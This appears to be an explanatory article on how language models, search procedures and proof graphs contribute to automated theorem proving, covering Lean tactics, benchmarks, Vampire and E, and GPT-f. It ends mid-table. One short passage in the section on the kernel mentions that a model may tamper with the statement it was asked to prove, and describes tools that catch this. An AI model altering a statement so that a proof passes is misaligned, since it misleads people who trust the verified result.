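# Language models inside automated theorem provers: what the model, the search and the graph each contribute

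## How a theorem prover with a language model is put together

An automated theorem prover is a program that searches for a proof of a given mathematical statement without human help. The idea is about as old as artificial intelligence. *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of the field by Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), lists among the early examples the Logic Theory Machine, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described in 1956 and which used rules of thumb to look for proofs in symbolic logic. For decades afterwards, most provers worked only by manipulating symbols. Many of today's strongest provers also contain a language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots. The model suggests steps or intermediate lemmas, a second program checks them, and some procedure decides what to try next. When such a system proves something hard, it is not obvious which part was responsible,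 and the people who build these systems disagree.

### Formal proofs, the kernel and tactics

A formal proof spells out every step in a precise logical language. Each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a computer can check the proof. Proofs in mathematics journals are written in prose and omit steps that trained readers can fill in. Mathematicians write formal proofs as code in software called a proof assistant, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq). Most recent systems in this field use Lean with Mathlib, a large shared library of definitions and theorems with checked proofs.

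The kernel is the small trusted part of a proof assistant that accepts or rejects a finished proof. According to Lean's reference manual, its kernel only checks proof terms, which are whole proofs written out in Lean's core language. The rest of the software helps to build the term, so a bug there can waste time but cannot get a bad proof past the kernel. Rocq divides the work the same way. *Type Checking in Lean 4* calls this arrangement by its usual name, the de Bruijn criterion. It suits language models well, since they often make mistakes, because nobody has to trust the model and a mistaken step wastes only the time and money spent on it.

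Proof terms are tedious to write by hand, so people (and models) mostly write tactics instead. A goal is a statement that still needs a proof, together with the hypotheses available for it. The proof state is the set of goals open at one moment. A tactic is a command that transforms a goal into simpler goals or closes it. A very small example, adapted from Lean's *Tactics*, a tutorial chapter, runs as follows:

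```
theorem small (p q : Prop) (hq : q) (hp : p) : p ∧ q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  exact hp
  constructor
  exact hq
  exact hp
```

Here p and q are any two propositions, and hp and hq are given proofs of p and q respectively. The claim is "p and q and p", which Lean groups as p ∧ (q ∧ p). The sign ⊢ below marks what still needs proof.

| Tactic just run | Goals open afterwards |
|---|---|
| none yet | ⊢ p ∧ q ∧ p |
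| `constructor` | ⊢ p, and ⊢ q ∧ p |
| `exact hp` | ⊢ q ∧ p |
| `constructor` | ⊢ q, and ⊢ p |
| `exact hq` | ⊢ p |
| `exact hp` | none |

Lean has a rule, `And.intro`, that combines a proof of A and a proof of B into a proof of "A and B". On a goal of that form, the tactic `constructor` uses this rule backward, replacing the goal with two new goals, A and B. The more general tactic `apply` does the same with any rule the user names. The tactic `exact` closes a goal with a proof that is already available. The proof is thus built backward, from the theorem to things already known. The Rocq chapter *Tactics* contrasts this with forward reasoning, which proves A and B first and then combines them, and is probably more common in proofs by humans.

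Lean can check a proof that is incomplete. The word `sorry` closes any goal without proving it. If the last three lines of the example are replaced with `sorry`, the file still compiles, with a warning, but q ∧ p remains unproved. A proof sketch is a proof that compiles in this way but leaves some lemmas unproved, and many of the systems in later sections plan their work by writing sketches. The gaps can be easy to miss because, according to Lean's manual, the editor shows tick marks beside a theorem even when another lemma it relies on contains a `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` reveals such a gap, because Lean turns each `sorry` into an axiom, an assumption without proof, called `sorryAx`.

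The kernel checks whether a formal statement has a valid proof, but it can't check whether the statement means what its author intended. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta about a simple loop around a language model, reports that its system could disprove the Poincaré conjecture as one collection had formalized it. The conjecture itself has been proved, but the formal version lacked a hypothesis. A model may also tamper with the statement it was supposed to prove. Lean's manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately misleading ones. For high-stakes cases, it recommends Comparator, a tool that builds the proof in an isolated environment and compares the statement with a trusted original.

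### Why proving is a search

Most proofs require more decisions than the example above. To prove "p or q", a prover has to choose which side to prove. The tactic `apply Or.inl` leaves the goal p, and `apply Or.inr` leaves the goal q. If the only hypothesis is a proof of q, `apply Or.inl` leaves a goal that can't be proved, but Lean accepts the step without an error. In an example from the tutorial, the goal 2 + 3 = 5 can be proved by calculation, but the tactic `generalize 3 = x` replaces the 3 with an arbitrary number and leaves 2 + x = 5, which can't be proved. Lean accepts this step without an error too.

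The number of possible sequences of steps grows very fast with their length. Jiang, Liang and colleagues list a 2024 prover, Alchemy, that tried 32 candidate tactics at each step. That gives 32¹⁰ sequences of ten tactics, or about a million billion, and a ten-tactic proof is short. There is also no general test for whether a branch can lead to a proof. In first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists", a fair search will eventually find a proof if there is one, but may run forever if there isn't. So a prover needs a way to guess which branches are worth more time and a rule for when to give up.

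There are two common ways to draw the search. *LeanDojo-v2* (Hsiang, George and colleagues, 2026) uses one of them for its software library, with each node a proof state and each edge a tactic. A tactic that fails leaves the state unchanged. A proof is a path from the starting state to a state with no goals, and the small example is a path through the six rows of the table.

The search can also be drawn as an AND/OR graph, which gives each goal its own node instead of grouping goals into whole proof states. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) builds a prover around such a graph. Its OR nodes are goals, and its AND nodes are decompositions, meaning ways of reducing a goal to subgoals. A goal counts as proved when at least one of its decompositions is proved, and a decomposition counts as proved when all its subgoals are proved or when it has none left.

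In a drawing of the same small theorem's proof, the goal p ∧ q ∧ p is at the top. The decomposition `constructor` is below it, with lines down to two goals, p and q ∧ p. The decomposition `exact hp` proves p and leaves no further goals. The goal q ∧ p has its own `constructor`, which leads to q and p. This p has the same hypotheses as the earlier one, so the line runs back to the existing node and one proof serves for both, whereas the tactic script contains `exact hp` twice. This sharing makes the drawing a graph rather than a tree.

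The top goal also has a second decomposition. The tutorial gives a shorter proof that starts with `apply And.intro hp`, which uses hp immediately and leaves only q ∧ p. Either decomposition is enough, and both need q ∧ p, so a prover that switched from one to the other would keep whatever it had established about that subgoal. Reusing that work matters little in a toy example, but in LEAP the nodes are entire lemmas, each of which may take many calls to a language model. A decomposition in LEAP is a proof sketch that compiles, with `sorry` allowed only in the newly proposed lemmas. The software rejects any addition that would make the graph circular, because a lemma could then be used in its own proof.

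### The parts of a modern system

The language model proposes ways to prove the goal. It can take the proof state as text and return the next tactic, write a whole proof at once, or suggest lemmas that would make the goal easier. In *FATE* (Jiang, He and colleagues, late 2025), experts graded the ordinary-language reasoning that several models produced on the way to a Lean proof, and found it correct much more often than the final code. The main weakness was in translating the reasoning into Lean, and invented Mathlib theorems were among the most common errors.

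The checker is the proof assistant. During the search, it returns error messages and the list of open goals, which the proposer can use in its next attempt. When the proof looks complete, the proof assistant's kernel checks whether it is valid.

Premise selection means choosing the theorems from a large library that are likely to be useful for a goal. Some systems train a separate model for this, while others give the language model a search tool. Hammers, such as Isabelle's Sledgehammer, select library facts, send the goal to an external symbolic prover and bring the proof back.

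The search procedure determines what to work on next. LEAP searches depth-first, following one line of decomposition and backtracking when it fails. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs, to divide its effort among branches according to how promising they have looked so far. Some systems have no prescribed procedure, and the model edits a file, reads the errors and chooses its next step.

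A language model works only from the text it is given, so it can't use a lemma it proved earlier unless the prover has stored that lemma in memory. LEAP keeps proved lemmas in its graph. Moalla and colleagues' system keeps the current proof file and a summary of what has worked and what has failed. Other provers carry lemmas over from one problem to the next.

The last part is the budget, which limits how many attempts, model calls, hours or dollars a system may use before it stops. A larger budget can raise a system's score as much as a better idea can.

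A scaffold, or harness, is everything around the language model: its tools, prompts, memory, search procedure and stopping rule. A graph scaffold stores goals, lemmas and alternative decompositions as an explicit graph and searches over it. In a simple loop, one model edits a proof, reads the checker's errors and continues, with no prescribed search structure.

### Attempts and test sets

The usual score is pass@k, the share of problems a system solves when allowed k independent attempts at each. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability s, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts therefore has about a 73% chance of solving it within 64 attempts.

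Repeated attempts do little, though, for problems far beyond the model's ability. Kung and colleagues ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no scaffold, 128 times on each of 30 olympiad-style problems. On average, 4.6% of the attempts succeeded. If that chance had been the same for every problem, 128 attempts would have solved nearly all of them. Instead, the model solved only six problems at least once, a pass@128 of 20%.

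The amount of work in one attempt varies widely. Moalla and colleagues note that one attempt by Goedel-Architect, a graph scaffold, allows up to 16 revisions of the proof plan, while one attempt by AxProverBase, a simple loop, allows 50 rounds. The papers on both systems report the result as pass@1. In Moalla and colleagues' own experiments, some successful single attempts were far longer, with up to 1,123 rounds of reflection and up to 95 hours of active work. Systems given the same number of attempts (the k in pass@k) can therefore do very different amounts of work, which is why the more careful recent comparisons measure cost in dollars.

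Four test sets come up repeatedly. The oldest is miniF2F, with 488 statements from school competitions and courses, half of them reserved for testing. It is no longer useful for measuring progress. *SqueezeBench* (Manrique, Xia and Szeider, 2026) reports that the best result rose from 29.2% when the set appeared in 2021 to 99.6% four years later.

The Lean version of PutnamBench has 672 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates in North America. It is also saturated, or nearly so, though it can still measure cost. Manrique and colleagues count four systems reported to have solved every problem. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), an agent running Claude Opus 5 proved all 672, using no more than seven compilations for half of them.

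FATE-X consists of 100 algebra problems at or beyond the level of a PhD qualifying exam. When Jiang, He and colleagues released it in November 2025, no model solved any of the problems in 64 attempts, and PhD students and postdocs in algebra, working in ordinary language under a time limit, scored 21%. By October 2026, Moalla and colleagues had solved 90 of the problems with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

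*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a project of Google DeepMind and several universities, is a growing collection of 7,559 Lean statements, of which 1,642 are open research conjectures. It includes frozen subsets of 100 problems each for stable comparisons. The main subset of solved problems is the least saturated of the sets here, with a best score of 78, also from Moalla and colleagues. Only half of its statements are research results, and the rest are textbook theorems and checks on definitions. An audit found four statements that are unprovable as written, so the highest possible score is 96. The matching subset of open problems started at zero by definition. The maintainers have since reclassified 17 of its 100 statements as solved, including three that had already been settled in the literature.

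### Two questions of credit

The natural way to measure what a language model adds to a prover is to compare the prover with one that has no language model. Such provers were already strong in some areas before language models arrived. Measuring what a scaffold adds to a language model means comparing the scaffolded model with the same model under less scaffolding.

Raw scores do not show how much each part of a prover contributes. On the solved subset of Formal Conjectures, Claude Opus 5 proved 38.6% of the statements when it had to write each proof in one go, and 68% when it could use Lean tools over many turns. Access to the checker clearly helps a great deal, but the second setting also lets the model do far more work per problem, so the gap combines the effect of the tools with the effect of the extra work. Comparisons between different systems are even harder to interpret. Jiang, Liang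 and colleagues note that their solve rates depend on the model's ability, the coverage of the library, the automation in the proof assistant, the interface and the budget.

Two kinds of experiment give better evidence of what each part contributes. A matched comparison runs two scaffolds with the same model and the same spending limit. An ablation removes or replaces one part of a system and measures how much worse the system performs.

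One of four competing views is that symbolic search does the proving, and the language model at most helps order the candidates that a systematic procedure would have worked through anyway.

The opposing view is that hard proofs depend on a lemma or construction that does not appear in the statement and that search would not reach in a reasonable time by enumerating steps, and that the model supplies it.

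The other two views concern the scaffold. Kung and colleagues hold that an explicit graph extends what a model can prove. A model that cannot write a long proof in one pass can still complete it in pieces if the system saves the proved pieces and reuses them across different plans.

Moalla and colleagues think a strong model in a simple loop is usually enough. They recommend giving the model efficient access to the checker and a realistic budget before designing any workflow for it, and they think newer models will probably do much of what such workflows do now.

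## The case that symbolic search does the proving

Programs had been proving theorems for more than sixty years before anyone added a language model to one. Researchers in that tradition usually see a prover as a search procedure with two guarantees. Its rules of inference are complete, so every statement that follows from the axioms has a proof using only those rules. Its search is fair, so it never puts off a possible step forever. Together, these guarantee that the prover will eventually find a proof if there is one. On this view, the rules and the search do the proving, even if learning a better order of steps may cut the time it takes from a year to a minute.

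### From the Logic Theorist to resolution

Newell and Simon wrote the Logic Theorist, also called the Logic Theory Machine, with the programmer Cliff Shaw. It proved theorems of propositional logic from Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's *Principia Mathematica* by searching backward from the goal. To prove B, it looked for a known theorem of the form "A implies B" and made A its new goal. To prove "A implies C", it could look for a known theorem "A implies B" and then try to prove "B implies C". A search succeeded when the current goal matched a known theorem. The program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter, one of them with a shorter proof than Whitehead and Russell had found.

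The Logic Theorist's rules of thumb could miss a proof. By 1960 the logician Hao Wang had written a program with a complete procedure for propositional logic, meaning one that finds a proof whenever one exists. It proved all the propositional theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, more than 200, within minutes. Symbolic theorem proving's preference for complete procedures over imitations of human reasoning goes back to results like this one.

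A computer can always decide whether a statement in propositional logic is true by checking cases, but first-order logic has no such test. Resolution, which John Alan Robinson published in 1965, became the dominant method there. To prove a conjecture by contradiction, the prover adds its negation to the axioms and rewrites everything as clauses, which are lists of alternatives of which at least one must hold. From "A or B" and "not A or C", resolution derives "B or C". If the clauses contain variables, the prover first looks for the most general substitution that makes the two versions of A identical, a step called unification. A clause with no alternatives can't be true, so deriving this empty clause shows that the negated conjecture contradicts the axioms, which proves the conjecture. Robinson showed that resolution can derive the empty clause from any inconsistent set of clauses.

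E and Vampire, two of the strongest provers of this type, use an extension of resolution called superposition. It adds rules for replacing equals with equals, and a fixed ordering of terms that blocks many redundant steps without losing completeness. Vampire has grown to around 200 inference rules, according to *Lean on Vampire Proofs* (2026), which describes a way to check Vampire's proofs in Lean.

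### The given-clause loop

Both provers organise the search around two sets of clauses, processed and unprocessed. At the start every clause is unprocessed. Jakubův, Chvalovský and colleagues (2023), in *MizAR 60 for Mizar 50*, describe the loop roughly as follows:

1. Pick the unprocessed clause with the best score. This is the given clause.
2. Simplify it with the processed clauses, and drop it if it adds nothing to them.
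3. Use it to simplify the processed clauses in turn.
4. Draw every possible inference between it and the processed clauses, and move it to the processed set.
5. Simplify and score the new clauses, and add them to the unprocessed set.

The prover stops when it derives the empty clause, which is a contradiction, or runs out of time. After each round it has drawn all inferences among the processed clauses. If no unprocessed clauses remain and it has found no contradiction, the set is saturated (hence the name "saturation prover"). If the inference rules are complete, saturation means the conjecture doesn't follow from the axioms.

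For a small example, suppose that 0 is even and that adding 2 to an even number gives an even number. The conjecture is that 4 is even. Here "+ 2" is a single operation, and the numbers 2 and 4 are short for 0 + 2 and (0 + 2) + 2. With the conjecture negated, there are three starting clauses:

- Even(0)
- not Even(x), or Even(x + 2)
- not Even(4)

The table leaves out simplification.

| Round | Given clause | New clauses |
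|---|---|---|
| 1 | Even(0) | none |
| 2 | not Even(4) | none |
| 3 | not Even(x), or Even(x + 2) | Even(2); not Even(2); not Even(x), or Even(x + 4) |
| 4 | Even(2) | Even(4) |
| 5 | not Even(2) | the empty clause |

In round 3, setting x to 0 and using Even(0) gives Even(2). Setting x to 2 and using "not Even(4)" gives "not Even(2)". Combining the rule with a copy of itself also gives a rule for adding 4. In round 5, the prover combines "not Even(2)" with Even(2), and nothing is left.

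A different choice in round 4 could have kept the prover from finding the proof. The rule for adding 4 combines with the original rule to give one for adding 6, then 8, and so on. A prover that always picked the newest of these rules would never reach the contradiction, even though it was only two steps away. Ordinary provers therefore prefer short clauses, since the empty clause is the shortest, and every few rounds they pick the oldest clause instead, so that no clause is passed over forever. Suda (2025), in *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement*, calls clause selection "arguably the most important choice point" in this kind of proving.

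### What these provers did alone

The most famous success of symbolic search is the proof of the Robbins conjecture. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of them say that x + y is commutative and associative. The third, with n for "not", is n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x. The problem stayed open until October 1996, when EQP, a prover for equations written by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory, found a proof after about eight days of computing. Steve Winker had already narrowed the problem by showing that it was enough to prove the existence of two elements C and D with n(C + D) = n(C). EQP proved this by finding, on its own, a long equational derivation that mathematicians had looked for and not found.

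A more recent example comes from the Equational Theories Project, a collaboration that worked out which of several thousand simple algebraic laws imply which others. *Experimental Results for Vampire on the Equational Theories Project* (Janota, 2025) found that Vampire alone could prove all the true implications in the study.

Provers of this kind also compete in an annual world championship. In July 2026 it had 23 entrants (Sutcliffe, *Proceedings of the 13th IJCAR ATP System Competition (CASC-J13)*, 2026), and Vampire won every division for the second year running (TU Wien Informatics, *World Champions in Trustworthy Software & AI*, 2026). Even Vampire is no longer purely hand-designed. A competition log from TPTP (2026), the problem library behind the contest, includes one of its strategies that loads a trained model file.

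Isabelle users got the practical benefit of these provers through Sledgehammer, the best-known hammer, which runs several of them on each goal. The provers return proofs that are hard to interpret, so Sledgehammer keeps only the list of facts each proof used, as *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (2019) explains. Isabelle's own methods then rebuild the proof from those facts, often with metis, a small built-in prover, and the kernel checks the result.

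Reported success rates depend heavily on the goals. Sascha Böhme and Tobias Nipkow ran Sledgehammer on 1,240 goals from a range of Isabelle theories, giving three provers two minutes each, and obtained rebuilt proofs for 48%. *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) calls the results "astounding" and notes that proving the same goals by hand might take years of labour. *The Elfe System* (2018) cites a rate of 34% on nontrivial goals. *QED at Large* (2020) gives rates as high as 70% for Isabelle benchmarks, and 44.5% for CoqHammer, a similar tool, on Rocq's standard library.

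*QED at Large* also warns that these rates don't carry over to projects in progress, where people are still reformulating their goals. I think some of the credit for the rates belongs to the people who wrote the finished libraries, because they had already found the right lemmas and cut the proofs into manageable pieces. Nobody has done that work for the competition problems of miniF2F, and Sledgehammer alone proved 10.4% of that test set in *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (2022). Adding some simple tactics raised this to 20.9%.

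### Learning which clause to pick

Some learned components in these provers are very small. A new version of Prover9, a descendant of EQP, entered the 2026 championship with McCune's inference algorithms unchanged. Its developer, Jeff Machado, added a set of 96 search strategies, a filter for large sets of axioms, and a learned decision tree of 147 nodes that chooses which strategies to try first. The entry in Sutcliffe's proceedings reports a gain of about a third over the 2009 version in internal tests.

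ENIGMA, first built inside E by Jakubův and Urban (2017), learns to choose the given clause. After each successful proof, it labels every clause that E selected. Clauses that appear in the proof are positive, and the rest are negative. It describes each clause by numbers, such as its length and counts of the short chains of symbols in it, and adds similar numbers for the conjecture. A classifier, either a set of decision trees or a graph neural network, learns to tell the two groups apart. In the next run, E chooses about half of its given clauses by the classifier's ranking and the rest by its ordinary rules. The new proofs become training data for the next round.

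A later version also predicts which pairs of clauses aren't worth combining. Since the prediction might be wrong, E puts the resulting clauses in a "freezer" instead of deleting them, and returns to them if it runs out of others. The design fits the tradition's view closely, because the learned part can delay a step but can't rule it out.

Jakubův and colleagues ran such cycles for months on 57,897 theorems from the library of the proof assistant Mizar. Their systems together proved 75% when given only the facts used in the human-written proofs, up from 56% about a decade earlier. When the systems had to choose the facts themselves, they proved 58.4%, up from 40.6%. The gain from clause guidance alone was smaller. On 2,896 development problems, with 420 seconds for each, they estimated the best achievable results at 49.4% for E, 53.0% for Vampire and 57.7% for ENIGMA with a graph network.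 Learned selectors chose the facts for all three provers, so learning had already helped E and Vampire, even without learned clause guidance.

The most informative experiments on this question are in Chvalovský, Suda and Urban (2026), in *Teaching Vampire New Tricks*. Their network has only about 250,000 parameters. One part reads the whole problem once, and smaller parts then score each new clause from its ancestry, its terms and a few simple features. Here the network alone decides which clause comes next. The gains over Vampire's default strategy, at roughly 12 seconds per problem, were large:

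| Problem collection | Problems | Default strategy | With trained guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPTP (used in training) | 15,500 | 8,511 | 10,864 |
| Mizar (unseen) | 5,000 | 1,543 | 3,101 |
| Isabelle (unseen) | 5,000 | 2,178 | 2,715 |
| Rocq, through CoqHammer (unseen) | 5,000 | 399 | 772 |

The network did not seem to learn much about proving in general. When Chvalovský and colleagues trained it on one collection of problems and tested it on another, Vampire usually did worse than with no guidance. They suspect the network mostly learns to cope with the way each collection encodes its problems. Training on all four collections at once largely removed the difficulty.

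They also ran two searches for new strategies on TPTP for 20 days, one with neural guidance and one without. The unguided strategies together solved 12,720 problems and the guided ones 13,195. Combined, they solved 13,247, so the unguided strategies solved 96% of the total. The difference was larger under a short time limit, where a schedule that mixed both kinds of strategy solved 76.1% of problems and the unguided schedule solved 67.8%. One would expect this pattern if learning mainly saves time.

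Trained guidance can make up for the loss of ordering restrictions that took decades to develop, which complicates the case for symbolic search. When Chvalovský and colleagues removed these restrictions, which limit the inferences superposition makes, the share of TPTP problems solved fell from 55.3% to 40.4%. Trained guidance then raised it to 61.3%, above the unguided default of 55.3%. Guidance with the full calculus did better still, at 70.3%.

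### Learning without completeness, and learning tactics

rlCoP, from Kaliszyk, Urban and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving*, starts from a much simpler prover. leanCoP, whose core fits in seven lines of code, works backward from a goal. It matches the goal with an opposite statement in some clause, and the other alternatives in that clause become new goals. It can also close a goal that contradicts one higher up on the same branch. To stay complete, leanCoP tries all shallow proofs before any deeper ones. Kaliszyk and colleagues dropped this rule on purpose, because it forces the prover through every shorter candidate before it can reach a long proof.

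In its place they used Monte Carlo tree search. From each position the program chooses the step with the highest value of

w/n + c · p · √(ln N / n)

where n is the number of times it has tried the step, N is the number of visits to the position, w is the total reward found beyond the step, p is a learned estimate of how promising the step is, and c is a constant. The first term favours steps that have done well, and the second favours promising steps that the program has rarely tried. After 2,000 trial runs it commits to one step and starts again from there. A second learned function estimates how close a position is to a finished proof.

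Without learning, rlCoP's tree search did worse than mlCoP, a version of leanCoP with the usual complete search. After training, rlCoP solved 1,624 of 3,252 unseen Mizar problems, against 1,143 for mlCoP with the same number of inferences. rlCoP took longer to make those inferences, because the learned functions cut the speed from about 64,000 inferences per second to 16,000. Giving mlCoP more inferences did not close the gap. On a smaller set of 2,003 problems, mlCoP solved 1,034 with 4 million inferences, while rlCoP solved 1,235 with 200,000, though rlCoP had trained on those problems.

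This result is mixed evidence for the view that symbolic search does the proving. The system uses no language model, and every proof still consists of ordinary symbolic steps, but the system improved by giving up the guarantee that is supposed to justify that view.

Other systems learn to predict tactics. *Graph2Tac* (Blaauwbroek, Olšák and colleagues, 2024) tests two in Rocq, both connected to the Tactician platform. The first is a k-nearest-neighbour method that needs no training. It keeps the 1,000 most recent proof steps, finds the earlier proof states most similar to the current one, and tries the tactics that worked there, unchanged. The second, also called Graph2Tac, is a graph neural network that predicts a tactic and the lemmas or hypotheses to use with it. It computes a representation of each new definition from the definition's parts, so it can use lemmas that did not exist when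 it was trained.

The test used 2,000 theorems from packages outside the training data, with ten minutes and one processor for each theorem. The nearest-neighbour method proved 25.8%, or 15.0% when it searched the old training proofs instead of recent ones. Graph2Tac proved 26.1%, or 17.4% without its representations of new definitions. A combination of the two proved 33.2% within the same time limit. On its own, each method proved at least 1.48 times as many theorems as any rival system, including CoqHammer and a transformer, the type of network behind language models. CoqHammer proved more theorems than the transformer, even when the transformer had a dedicated graphics processor.

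That transformer was about the size of a small GPT-2, and Blaauwbroek and colleagues trained it only on Rocq proofs. Current language models are vastly larger and trained on a great deal of mathematics, so we can infer little about them from this comparison. But it shows how much a prover can gain from information about the project it is working on, even with a method as simple as looking up similar cases.

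### Long chains, invented terms and induction

A completeness guarantee assumes unlimited time and memory. In practice, the number of possible inferences grows roughly with the square of the number of processed clauses, and a prover may run out of memory well before it completes a long proof. Some Mizar proofs run to hundreds of lines, and Jakubův and colleagues call it "so far unrealistic" to bring their 75% success rate close to 100%.

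Proofs that need an invented object are hard for saturation provers. A mathematician may begin by defining a function that does not appear in the theorem, but a saturation prover builds its terms by matching clauses it already has. If the useful term appears at all, it is among an enormous number of useless ones.

Induction adds a further difficulty because it has a separate instance for every property of numbers, and the prover has to pick the property. *Can LLM Aid in Solving Constraints with Inductive Definitions?* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the law x · y = y · x as an example, with multiplication defined step by step in its first argument. Induction on x leaves the goal (x + 1) · y = y · (x + 1). The definition turns the left side into x · y + y, but it doesn't apply to the right side, where the sum is in the second argument. The proof needs the lemma y · (x + 1) = y · x +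 y, which itself needs an induction. The solver cvc5 fails to prove the law, although it has built-in support for induction.

Symbolic programs can search for lemmas too. Feng and colleagues explain that cvc5 enumerates small conjectures, filters out those that fail quick checks, and tries to prove the rest. Vampire replaces repeated expressions in a goal with variables, which can give a more general statement that is easier to prove. *Lemmas* reports that systematic lemma generation led to an automatic proof of a theorem about a single axiom for propositional logic, due to Carew Meredith, that TPTP had rated as unsolved since 1997. Only one system had proved it before, after intensive hand-tuning by Larry Wos.

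That problem comes from a very restricted kind of logic, where the possible lemmas all have a similar form. For inductive proofs in general, Feng and colleagues find that enumeration works for simple lemmas but often fails for more complicated ones. The reply shows that inventing lemmas doesn't require a language model, but so far the known symbolic methods work only on a limited range of problems.

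### What language models decide when they work with Vampire or E

Language models are badly suited to choosing the given clause because a prover makes that choice thousands of times in one search. Even the first modern neural networks in E, which were far smaller than today's language models, were too slow to replace ordinary clause selection, as *Improving ENIGMA-Style Clause Selection While Learning From History* (2021) recounts. In recent systems, the model instead makes a few large decisions, usually about lemmas.

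Feng and colleagues use the model only to propose lemmas. A solver, cvc5 by default, first tries the goal alone. If it fails, the model takes the definitions and the goal and generates conjectures. Some are false, such as x + 0 = 0, and others are true but useless. The solver filters them, checks whether the rest would suffice to prove the goal, and then tries to prove each one in the same way, calling the model for more lemmas if necessary. On 706 problems, this method's success rate was at least 25% higher than that of existing solvers, including cvc5 and Vampire.

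The model has more control in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), where it guides a tree search over Isabelle proof states. If the search runs out of budget, the system passes the most promising unfinished states to Sledgehammer, which runs E, Vampire and other provers on them. Sledgehammer can often finish the proof from these states even though it could not prove the original goal. Thor, a 2022 system, had already combined a language model with Sledgehammer.

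How much symbolic provers can prove depends heavily on how finely someone has divided the proof. In *Case study* (2026), an experiment with a proof that √2 is irrational, people supplied the structure of the two main results, and Claude proved simple properties and sometimes proposed lemmas. Vampire and E proved 5 of the 10 lemmas in an intermediate version and 9 of the 12 in the final version, which had smaller steps.

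In *Proof Strategy Extraction from LLMs for Enhancing Symbolic Provers*, Fang, Sun and Xiong (2025) use a language model only to prepare lemmas for a symbolic prover. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write ordinary-language proofs of existing Rocq theorems and turn the individual steps into general lemmas with formal proofs. This produced 4,583 lemmas from 2,394 theorems. With these lemmas available and no model running, CoqHammer's success rate on other theorems rose by 13.41%. Some of the useful lemmas were almost trivial. In one case, CoqHammer could not prove that xⁿ · x = x · xⁿ until it had the lemma that x¹ = x.

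Fang and colleagues still see a place for purely symbolic provers, because these run on an ordinary computer and keep confidential code private. Their experiment also shows how hard it is to separate the search's contribution from the language model's. CoqHammer found the new proofs on its own, but it had failed to find them until a language model wrote the missing lemmas.

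## The case that the language model supplies what search lacks

CoqHammer got stuck without the lemma x¹ = x, which is an easy example of how many proofs depend on something that appears nowhere in the goal. This can be a witness, which is an object that proves a claim of the form "there exists an x such that ...", or a lemma used in the middle of the proof. Logicians call the use of such a lemma a cut.

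A language model writes text, so it can propose a term that no inference rule has produced. A learned clause selector such as ENIGMA can't supply a missing witness or lemma, because it only ranks clauses that the rules have already produced. In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) explain the difficulty by comparing formal proof with Go. Each position in Go allows a finite number of moves, but a single proof step has infinitely many possibilities, because a tactic can contain a witness or a lemma, which can be almost any expression.

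### A proof that needs an invented function

Suppose a program starts with two whole numbers, x and y. As long as x is at least 0, it replaces x with x + y and y with y − 1. To prove that the program always stops, it is enough to show that there is a measure, which is a function of x and y that is a natural number in every round and gets smaller each round. Natural numbers can't decrease forever, so the program must stop.

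Neither variable will do as the measure. y falls in every round but has no lower limit, and x may grow for a long time before it starts to fall. Medley and Manolios (2026), in *Feedback & Synthesis in LLM-Assisted Termination Proofs*, give a measure that works, m = (y + 1)² + 2x. If the program starts with x = 3 and y = 2, x takes the values 3, 5, 6, 6, 5, 3 and 0 before it turns negative, while m goes 15, 14, 13, 12, 11, 10, 9. The general proof takes one line of algebra:

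(y + 1)² + 2x − [y² + 2(x + y)] = 1

Checking the measure is easy, but finding it is harder, because nothing in the program or the claim mentions a square.

The hard part is knowing which form of measure to try, not the infinite number of possible measures. Given the form ay² + by + cx + d, a program could find the measure without any learning. In each round, that expression falls by (2a − c)y + (b − a), which equals 1 for every y if c = 2a and b = a + 1. Setting a = 1 and d = 1 gives the measure above.

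Another of Medley and Manolios's examples needs a different form of measure. As long as 0 < a < b, the program replaces a with 3a and b with 2b. Both numbers grow, but the ratio b/a shrinks by a third each time, so 3b/a rounded down is a valid measure. A search through quadratic polynomials would not include it. The built-in termination analysis of ACL2s, the proof assistant in the study, fails on this program. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b found the measure in two of twenty attempts.

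*Peano* (2022) takes the opposite approach and designs a proof language in which the prover always chooses its next step from a finite list. It points out that a prover in any proof language has finitely many choices if it writes one character at a time, but that an untrained program would have virtually no chance of writing a valid proof this way. Language models are therefore useful if they give a reasonable probability to the rare steps that help.

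### GPT-f

Polu and Sutskever's *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (2020) first applied the idea to a large library of proofs. They thought the main weakness of automated provers, compared with people, might be that they cannot produce original mathematical terms. Their prover, GPT-f, works in Metamath, a proof system with no high-level tactics. Every step applies an earlier theorem and specifies what to substitute for its variables.

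Polu and Sutskever give the example 3 + 2 = 5. One way to prove it is to find some B with 3 + 2 = B and B = 5, and the proof in the library uses B = 4 + 1. A symbolic prover could find this B by leaving it as a variable and matching B = 5 with the definition of 5 as 4 + 1, although Polu and Sutskever write that B "can hardly be discovered mechanically". The argument needs examples like the measures above, where no definition in the library contains the missing term.

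GPT-f uses a language model to generate 32 candidate steps at a time. It then works on the goals produced by the steps the model rated highest, a method called best-first search. GPT-f proved 56.22% of the theorems in a held-out test set, compared with 21.16% for MetaGen-IL, the previous best prover for Metamath.

MetaGen-IL also used neural networks, however, including one that generated substitutions. They had about 300,000 parameters in total, and GPT-f's final model had 774 million. The comparison therefore shows what a larger and better-trained generator adds. Polu and Sutskever's results on their validation set give an idea of where the gain came from:

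| Version of GPT-f | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
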